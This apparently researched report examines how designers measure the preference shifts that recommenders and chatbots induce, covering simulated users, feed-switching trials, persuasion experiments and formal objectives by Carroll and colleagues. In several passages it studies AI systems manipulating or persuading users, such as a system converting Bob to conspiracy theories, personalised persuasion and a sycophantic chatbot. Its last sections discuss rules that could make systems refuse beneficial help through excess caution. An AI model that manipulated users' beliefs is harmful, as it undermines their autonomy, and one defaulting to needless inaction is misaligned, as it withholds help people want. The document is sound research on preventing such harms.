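The simulated users were also too alike. Among real users, the variation within one person's behaviour was 0.29 times the variation between people, but among simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87 times. A check that uses such a simulator could easily miss a recommender that pushes some users to one extreme and others to the opposite extreme.

A simulator's excessive enthusiasm would largely cancel in the baseline subtraction if it were the same under every policy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) found that it varies with both the person and the tactic. The study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. For eventual buyers, the simulated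 messages roughly matched the real ones. For customers who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75 percent of the time and real ones 45 percent.

A sales agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch more often than real customers justify. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut its average error to a fifth of the original, but mostly because it made the eventual buyers too reluctant. The evidence comes from one company and relies on a language model's classifications, although a second model gave similar results.

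Other tests found similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. But in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Designers therefore can't correct for the error by lowering every estimate by the same amount.

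### Simulated change over time

A baseline check needs accurate predictions of change, but people simulated by language models can change their answers by chance. When researchers asked real people the same survey questions twice, ten days apart, they switched sides on 8.1 percent of answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that common simulation methods switched on 14.9 to 18.1 percent, although nothing had happened to the simulated people between the two answers. A before-and-after check with such a simulator would report these chance switches as changes of opinion. The paper's method lowered the rate to 7.4 percent with one language model. That makes the simulated people about as steady as real ones, but it doesn't establish that they would change their minds for the same reasons.

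Language models also inaccurately simulate how people influence each other. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the private opinions of 2,788 Americans before and after they discussed a controversial topic in groups of four. Language models then played the same people, starting from their real opinions, and the simulated groups converged more strongly than the human ones. Training the models on some of the human discussions reduced this excess convergence, but the simulated opinions still changed differently from the real ones. In the main test, as in Carroll and colleagues' procedure, the models continued from their own earlier output.

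The discussions lasted less than half an hour, whereas a natural preference shift can take months or years. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) calls simulation over long periods an unsolved problem. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), simulated opinions shifted abruptly where a standard mathematical model predicted gradual change, but that comparison was with another model, not people.

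### When the two simulated readers are different people

Even a simulator that imitates people well can distort the comparison between a policy and its baseline. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a short description leaves most of a person's traits unspecified, and that a language model fills them in from everything in the conversation, including the treatment. Let $L$ be the description, $X$ the person's full set of traits and $A$ the treatment. In a randomised experiment, both groups have the same distribution of traits, $P(X \mid L)$. In the simulation, the distribution is $P(X \mid A, L)$, so the treatment partly determines traits that should have been fixed before it was applied.

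Suppose designers describe a reader only as a 30-year-old woman and simulate her on two front pages, one full of crime stories and one with randomly chosen stories. On the crime page, the model may simulate a woman who has always loved crime stories. Her final interest in them will be higher than on the random page, and the designers will count the whole difference as an induced shift, even though part of it arose because the simulated women had different interests from the start.

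To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about traits that the treatment can't change. In one test, an AI agent gave simulated users a favourable or unfavourable recommendation of a book or film, and the researchers then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics. The answers often differed between the two versions, but the size of the difference varied widely between models. For films, the two oldest and smallest models showed very little difference, perhaps because they infer less from context.

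A partial remedy is to add more traits to the description and keep them the same in both versions. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the mismatch worse, but adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment usually reduced it, though not for every model. Lin and colleagues conclude that designers should treat such simulations as observational studies unless they have evidence to the contrary.

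Despite these errors, simulators may be useful for some comparisons. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test, simulations predicted the direction of differences between groups better than their size. On one question, a simulator predicted that 4 percent of residents would say they knew nothing about the subject, but 56 percent did. In the 2022 table, too, the ranking is correct but the size is wrong. Designers can therefore trust a simulator more to rank two recommenders by their influence on readers than to show whether either stays below a fixed limit.

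### Reducing the errors

The most direct remedy is to train the simulator on logs from many different recommenders. Carroll and colleagues hope this variety will help a simulator predict the effects of a new recommender. But variety from step to step isn't enough, since the effects of a month of similar stories may not be visible in logs where the mix changes every day. Designers also have good reason not to collect some of the data they need, because learning how readers respond to a manipulative recommender would require manipulating some of them.

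Designers can also test the simulator on choices held out of its training data. In the 2022 experiments, a more accurate choice model predicted held-out choices better, so Carroll and colleagues suggest using this test to improve the choice model step by step. The test can rule out a simulator but can't confirm one, because different explanations, such as a stronger taste and more consistent clicking, can predict the same clicks. If the held-out choices come from the old recommender, the test also reveals little about users' choices under the new one.

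Another approach is to train an ensemble of several simulators that start from different random settings or learn from different parts of the logs. Their forecasts tend to diverge where the data are thin. If five simulators estimate an induced shift of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.22 and 0.28, the average is 0.17, but the estimates are too spread out for designers to rely on it. Agreement is harder to interpret, because simulators that share a wrong choice model can all make the same mistake, as can language models that learned from similar texts.

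Designers can use this disagreement to set a conservative penalty. They can judge a recommender by the highest of the five estimates, 0.28, or subtract an amount from its score that grows with the spread. Training is then less likely to steer the recommender towards situations where one simulator happens to be wrong. But such a penalty favours whatever the site already does. If the present recommender has been narrowing readers' tastes for years, the simulators will have plenty of data about narrow front pages and will give similar estimates for them, while a more varied page will be penalised as risky because they have little data about it.

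If the simulators make different predictions about what readers would want after a year of random stories, the baseline is uncertain. Choosing a more cautious recommender doesn't remove that uncertainty, because designers compare every recommender with the same baseline.

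## Measuring the baseline with people who did not use the system

A news site can measure the baseline with real readers instead of simulating it. It randomly assigns half its readers to the recommender's front page and the other half, the control group, to a chronological one, then compares the two groups' interests a few months later. Both groups live through the same events, such as elections, so designers don't have to assume how interests drift or predict how readers would react to an unfamiliar page. The designers still have to measure interests, usually with a survey, and they can't start until the system is ready for real users.

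Write $Y_i(1)$ for the interest in crime stories that reader $i$ would have after using the recommender, and $Y_i(0)$ for the interest she would have after using the chronological page. Her own induced shift is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, but she uses only one of the pages, so nobody can observe both terms. Because chance decided who saw which page, however, the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the other group's average would have been. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates

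$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1) - Y(0)\right],$$

the average effect over the population that took part. An average effect of 0.05 could mean that every reader shifted by 0.05, or that one reader in ten shifted by 0.50 and the rest not at all. Comparing the effect in different kinds of reader can narrow this down, but no trial of this kind recovers one person's path.

A control group is a poor replacement for a simulator during training, because the penalty of Carroll and colleagues and the path-specific score of Farquhar and colleagues both need a baseline for each user at each step, and a trial supplies only a few averages. Designers can use those averages to check the simulator. If it predicts an average interest of 0.55 without the recommender and the control group's average is 0.61, the simulator's baseline is wrong.

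Detecting small effects also requires many people. By a standard rule, a trial needs about $16/\delta^2$ people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person and the average.) Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,600 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 requires about 40,000.

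### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, a random group of consenting users saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, knowledge of the news or political participation. A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users, with no detectable effect on eight measures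 of attitudes and beliefs.

Both trials removed something that participants were already using. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could also test the effect of adding an algorithm, because about a quarter of their participants were already using X's chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept their existing feed and served as controls. The table gives the effect of each switch. "Points" are percentage points, and positive figures in the first row mean more conservative views.

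| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Thinking the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
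| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All of the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero, while none in the second column are. The first-column estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for the combined measure that runs from 0.04 to 0.21. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

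Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and users who switched it on began following some of them. Among participants whose feeds the researchers could record, those who had switched it on would afterwards have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts even on a chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts, just as the crime reader in the earlier example stayed in her discussion group after the recommender stopped promoting crime. Removing a recommender from experienced users can therefore show no effect even if the recommender once had a large one.

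The two columns also describe different people. The experiment randomized who switched feeds within each column, but users had chosen their starting feed themselves, and those who had picked the chronological one tended to be older and better educated. Reweighting the sample for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample is too small to test this party difference reliably.

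*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a different baseline on X. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model moved posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 people, which changed their affective polarisation. This experiment measured the effect of one kind of post, whereas Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of X's whole algorithm against a chronological feed.

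To estimate the effect of an entire platform, researchers pay people to leave it. The Meta project included a trial among 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom, chosen at random, deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving reduced users' reported net votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance, and an earlier deactivation trial in 2018 reduced polarisation. The baseline in such trials includes whatever people do instead of using the platform. In the chronological-feed trial, users who found their feed less engaging moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube.

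### Bots that copy a user and then stop choosing

Researchers without a platform's cooperation can replace the second group of people with automated accounts. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) picked 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, 93 from people who watched far-right news to varying degrees and 32 from people who watched centrist news. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, so that YouTube's recommender received the same evidence about all four.

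Then the bots parted. One went on to the person's next 60 videos. The second always played the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked a sidebar recommendation at random, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by its partisanship and defined the user's preference as

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}},$$

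where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the partisanship of what the real person watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ that of what a rule-following bot watched. On average, this difference was positive for all three rules, which means that the bots watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right news in the history. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate.

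This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in those years pulled people towards extremes if they just followed its suggestions. But measuring an induced shift requires knowing what a person would have watched without the recommender, and the bots only show what she would have watched by following its recommendations. Suppose a viewer's videos have an average partisanship of 0.20 and her bot's have 0.12. If she would have averaged 0.10 without any recommendations, YouTube has doubled the partisanship of what she watches, even though its own suggestions are milder than her choices. Her real viewing records can't show what she would have watched without recommendations, because YouTube was recommending videos to her at the time. Bots can be used to test how a recommender responds to a person, but they have no opinions, so they can't be used to measure how it affects the person's opinions.

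This limitation was an advantage in a second experiment, which studied only the recommender. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate news, and within 30 videos of the switch, far-right videos had almost disappeared from their sidebars. Far-right videos stayed on the homepage longer, especially for bots that had watched 120 of them rather than 30. A person who changes her mind may therefore keep getting recommendations based on the platform's record of her old tastes for a while.

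### Measuring what users have learned after treatment ends

In an ordinary trial, the treated group sees a different system from the control group, and months of using that system may also have changed its members. Designers checking for influence want to measure only that change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separates the two effects in its search engine. They wanted to know whether showing people more or worse advertisements makes them less willing to click on advertisements in general, an effect they call ads blindness.

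The first method adds a post-period. One group of users sees the new system, B, for several months while the control group sees the old one, A. Then, in the post-period, both groups see A. Since everybody now has the same system, any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced before.

A post-period produces no results until the treatment has ended, so Google added a second method. On each day of the trial, it randomly picked fresh users from a large pool that normally saw A and showed them B for that day only. Both these users and the long-term group saw B, but only the long-term group was used to it, so comparing them each day shows what people are learning while the trial is still running.

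The two methods are the two ways of splitting a gain that context swapping produces, carried out with real people. Write $Y(h, s)$ for the score of users who have lived with system $h$ and see system $s$ today. Then

$$\text{post-period: } Y(B, A) - Y(A, A), \qquad \text{daily comparison: } Y(B, B) - Y(A, B).$$

On the news site from the swapping example, the context's share of the gain would be 14 points if measured with a post-period and 15 if measured with the daily comparison. The site's designers could fill in all four scores without a simulator or archived clicks.

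In Google's trials, people's willingness to click changed gradually and levelled off along roughly exponential curves. Whether it rose or fell depended on how good the advertisements had been. As a result, Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years. A short trial would have favoured showing more advertisements, because they earn more money until users learn to ignore them.

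Hohnhold and colleagues point out that these measurements describe whole groups, not individual users. They also identify users by cookies, small files that a browser stores, so people who delete their cookies drop out of the long-term group. The method can detect a change in behaviour but not its cause. Someone who clicks less on advertisements may have lost interest in shopping or learned that the advertisements are bad.

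Some companies keep a small group of users, called a holdout, on the baseline for years. In 2013 Facebook began withholding advertisements from 0.5 percent of its users, and the experiment was still running more than nine years later. A holdout that long comes much closer to showing what people would be like without the system than removing it for a few weeks does.

### Trials with conversational AI

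A feed can usually be compared with another way of ordering the same posts, but a chatbot has no such obvious substitute, and trials of its influence have used very different comparisons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used several at once, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. They talked with either one of several recent AI models or a human persuader who had a cash incentive to succeed. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

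| Comparison condition | Extra shift with the persuasive AI, in points | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat with an AI | 12.9 | The persuasive conversation as a whole |
| Ordinary member of the public | 8.2 | Replacing an untrained person with AI |
| Winner of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | Replacing a talented amateur |
| Professional canvasser | 5.9 | Replacing somebody who persuades for a living |
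| Elite competitive debater | 4.6 | Replacing a trained arguer who has prepared |
| AI held to human speed and message length | 4.2 | The speed and volume of the AI's messages |

The first figure is derived by addition from the others that Hackenburg and colleagues report, and the last comes from a single experiment. All six measure the influence of much the same AI, yet the largest is three times the smallest. None is the correct size of the effect in general, because each answers a different question. A designer who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its users' opinions needs the first row. A government that worries about campaigns replacing their canvassers with chatbots needs the fourth. A trial that compared the chatbot with a written leaflet would measure what conversation adds to the arguments themselves.

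The neutral chat is a good control because people may change their answers simply from being asked twice, or from having just spent 15 minutes typing to a machine. Both effects cancel when the control group does the same. But the comparison also cancels any influence that chatting with an AI has regardless of topic, so the neutral chat isn't a "no AI" condition.

The last row suggests that the AI persuaded people by making many factual claims. Without restrictions, it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to a debater's pace, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whether AI persuasion leaves people better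 informed therefore depends on the accuracy of what it displaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is misleading too.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

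Other trials compare one chatbot with another. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI always argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their age, job, income and values. In that group, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the other participants. The group that received personalized arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking and said they felt more influenced. They did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a company that looked only at such ratings would have missed the effect.

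The difference of 24.2 points measures only the effect of personal details in the argument, because every participant talked to an AI that was trying to persuade them. Even the plainest version had been given their initial ranking and their reasons for it. Some of the 35 percent might have changed their minds after a few minutes' thought without talking to anyone. Estimating that share would have required another group that ranked the stocks twice with no conversation in between. The sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues has the same structure, since its comparison was a less flattering chatbot.

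### How the comparison can fail

A control group shows what would happen without the system only if the system doesn't affect that group. Suppose that average interest in crime would be 0.80 if everybody used the recommender and 0.55 if nobody did. In a trial where half the readers use it, they send crime stories to friends in the control group, whose interest rises to 0.62. The treated readers have fewer friends sending them such stories than they would after a full launch, so their interest reaches only 0.78. The trial then measures an effect of 0.16 instead of 0.25. Iyer lists this problem as one possible explanation for the result on Facebook, where people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds. Designers can reduce the problem by assigning each town or circle of friends to a single condition, but they then have far fewer independent units to compare.

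Comparing groups of users cannot reveal an influence that affects every group equally. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can change what people write, because they learn which posts it rewards. Both groups in a feed experiment draw on the same stock of posts, so comparing them misses this effect. Chatbot studies have a similar problem. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and researchers can keep a control group away from AI during a session but not for the months before a follow-up survey.

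The platform can also change the control condition during a trial. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the 2020 election, several of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered the algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues were comparing with a chronological one. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the trial.

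If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the trial, it would have been roughly 78 without them, and the gap would have been about 22 percent instead of 41. The correction is uncertain because the changes came partway through, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop. The trial tested a feed that Meta had temporarily made safer, so its results can't show that the feed people used before and afterwards was harmless. Gauthier and colleagues warn that X could likewise have altered its algorithm during their study without their knowledge.

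Short trials miss changes that build up slowly. If learning follows an exponential curve, as it did in Google's data, the share of the eventual change that has happened by day $t$ is

$$1 - 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the time it takes to get halfway. With a halfway point of 30 days, a trial of seven days like those that Meta ran on its chat characters would capture 15 percent of the eventual change, and one of 90 days would capture 88 percent. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the 2020 trials, describes political attitudes as "very sticky" in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. He and his colleagues accept that a longer study, or one outside an election campaign, might have come out differently.

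Trials can also overstate an effect by measuring it at its height. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 answered. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The donation experiment found no detectable effect after four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect on most people. The trial can't show whether the remaining effects add up over the hundreds of conversations people have with chatbots in practice.

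A lasting effect also spoils trials in which the same people try both systems in turn, because the first system has already changed them. A break between the two helps only if the effect fades in that time, and on X it persisted in the list of accounts people followed. Trial designers who suspect lasting effects need new users for the control group, or at least users who have never had the system.

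### The counterfactual test in the EU AI Act

A ban in the EU's AI Act also depends on a counterfactual. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to take one "that they would not have otherwise taken", and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, draw on consumer law to explain material distortion and distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The article doesn't specify how to establish what somebody would otherwise have decided, but it covers groups as well as individuals, so a randomised trial could provide part of the evidence. In the experiments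 by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader. Replacing the human with the AI therefore changed the outcome for about one opponent in six, but nobody can tell which ones. A court deciding about a single user would need other evidence, and a change of opinion would not by itself satisfy the article's conditions on technique and harm.

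## When influence is welcome and the baseline is not a good standard

Even a perfectly measured baseline only describes what would have happened to a person, which may not have been good for her. Suppose a woman's interest in online gambling would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 over a year if nobody intervened. A counselling chatbot that keeps it at 0.50 has induced a shift of −0.30, while one that ignores the problem has induced none. A check that penalises every departure from the baseline will rate the second chatbot higher. The same check would penalise a good maths tutor for leaving a pupil enjoying problems she would otherwise have avoided, and it would penalise a better tutor more, because the pupil would end up further from her baseline.

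Some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and a comparison with random recommendations can't separate those changes from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022) raise this objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* against both the 2022 penalty on preference shifts and path-specific objectives, though they find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising.

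Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems can fail by changing people's values illegitimately or by preventing legitimate changes. A strict baseline check guards against the first fault but can cause the second. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a user named Charlie wanted at the start. If Charlie initially approved of his unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

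### The same numbers with two different stories

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version is

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

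Here $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could reach, and each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, so an action can change both. The same person may therefore judge the same action differently at different times, and designers have to choose which judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reachable reward function.

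Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The rewards per step are as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob's original views | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The case is ambiguous because the system should never show him such material according to his original views, but should always show it according to his later ones.

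Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's judgements as he makes them. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 at first and then earns 100 at each of the remaining $H-1$ steps, for a total of $100H - 200$. Influence pays when

$$100H - 200 > 10H, \quad \text{or} \quad H > \frac{200}{90} \approx 2.2.$$

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from constant exposure |
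|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the system does best by converting Bob, because his original self objects only once while the gain grows with every step. Carroll and colleagues generalize this to simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. They prove that influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it.

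Giving Bob's objection more weight when the horizon is longer, since he would be a conspiracy theorist for longer, might not settle the disagreement. The later Bob could raise his own figures in response, and the two could keep raising them indefinitely.

The same numbers also fit a case in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. But the two cases have identical actions, payoffs and transitions, so a rule that uses only these must treat them alike.

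This is a problem for baseline checks too, because the two departures from the baseline are the same size. The cases differ in facts that the model leaves out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Designers could try to add such facts, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and measure everything relevant. They invented the payoffs, so the examples prove that a rule can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

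### Why untouched preferences can still reward influence

Judging the system by preferences it hasn't influenced works for Bob, who originally values doing nothing at 10 and exposure at −100. It fails for Derek, in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it and value each step at −10.

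Suppose the ambitious Derek values each step as a poet at 20 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. Ten steps as a poet are worth 200 by his initial preferences, although he would experience them as −100. His natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, because without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious. A system judged by either standard will turn him into a poet and keep him one, which changes his preferences a great deal.

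A path-specific objective would not prevent this, because the assistant earns its reward for the poetry and Derek's dislike is only a side effect. The 2022 penalty would make it worse, since the departure it measures is −10 − 20 = −30 per step, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

Clickbait is a more everyday case. A reader who trusts a site finds a clickbait headline more appealing than ordinary news, but clicking on it makes her lose that trust. If the site had shown her only ordinary news, she would still trust it. A recommender scored by those natural preferences will show clickbait at every step, because the imagined reader never loses trust. In this example, a recommender that maximised the real reader's engagement over a longer horizon would do better. Her loss of trust would lower its later score, so it would save clickbait for the final step.

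### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, Derek and Diana, assuming that Bob starts with his original views, Diana starts tired, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Judgement that counts at each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current one | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
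| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | Convert | Encourage until the last step | Nudge |
| Initial reward | The one the person started with | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One that designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
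| Natural-shifts reward | The one the person would have had under inaction | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, provided that preferences develop as they would under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The first five don't use a baseline. Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 by his final judgement, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to how chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which people also give afterwards. Privileged reward works only if designers already know which of a person's possible judgements is right. Some proposals of this kind use what the person would want if they knew more and thought more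 clearly, but nobody can observe that.

Natural-shifts reward uses the natural reward evolution, the course that a person's states of mind would take under inaction:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The baseline standard permits any influence whose results would please the person's baseline self, which is why Derek becomes a poet. It also can't help people grow beyond that self. Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer's influence, so the trainer never nudges her, even though she would be glad afterwards.

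Constrained real-time reward explicitly rules out influence. The system maximises the person's current judgements, but may choose only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. A news site could still speed up its pages or remove duplicate stories, as long as neither affected how readers' interests developed. But for Bob, Derek and Diana, every action except inaction changes how their states of mind develop.

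How much this forbids depends on what designers count as part of a state of mind. If beliefs count, a tutor isn't allowed to teach anything. Carroll and colleagues think a change in beliefs usually shouldn't count as a change in the reward function. But current methods of learning people's preferences from their feedback mix beliefs with the reward function, along with moods and biases.

### A veto for every possible self

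With the last objective, Carroll and colleagues try to allow beneficial influence without deciding which of a person's selves is right. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction under every reachable reward function:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ with every step scored by $R_\theta$. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this set such that no other policy in the set is better for one self without being worse for another.

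The main attraction of unambiguous desirability is that designers never have to compare the rewards assigned by a person's different selves. Such comparisons can produce absurd results. Suppose a person's first reward function gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and her second gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both favour inaction. But a system that maximises real-time reward will choose influence whenever at least two steps remain, because it then collects 20 per step under the second function instead of 5 under the first. Unambiguous desirability rules this out because influence scores 5 points per step less than inaction under both functions.

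Influence can still pass this test. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future self would prefer the career it ended up in, but all of Taylor's selves, including the present one, agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one, and if designers break the tie arbitrarily, their choice will shape Taylor's working life.

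Agreement of this kind is rare, as Bob's case shows. Suppose a policy shows him conspiracy theories in $k$ of $H$ steps on average. By his original views, its total is

$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k.$$

Doing nothing earns $10H$, so the policy passes only if $k$ is zero. Changing the payoffs would hardly help. Even if Bob valued exposure at 9.99 instead of −100, his original views would still rule it out, however much the later Bob enjoyed it. In Derek's case, the objection comes from an unhappy poet who would exist only if the system acted.

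The rule can also become stricter as systems become more capable. The set $\Theta$ contains every state of mind that some available policy could produce. A more persuasive system can produce more of these states, and any one of them can rule out an action, even if the system never produces that state. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to often recommend inaction in practice. For the gambler, that would mean no counselling if any state of mind she could reach made counselling look worse than being left alone.

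Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between making systems so cautious that they do little and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such questions.

### Using the baseline as an alarm

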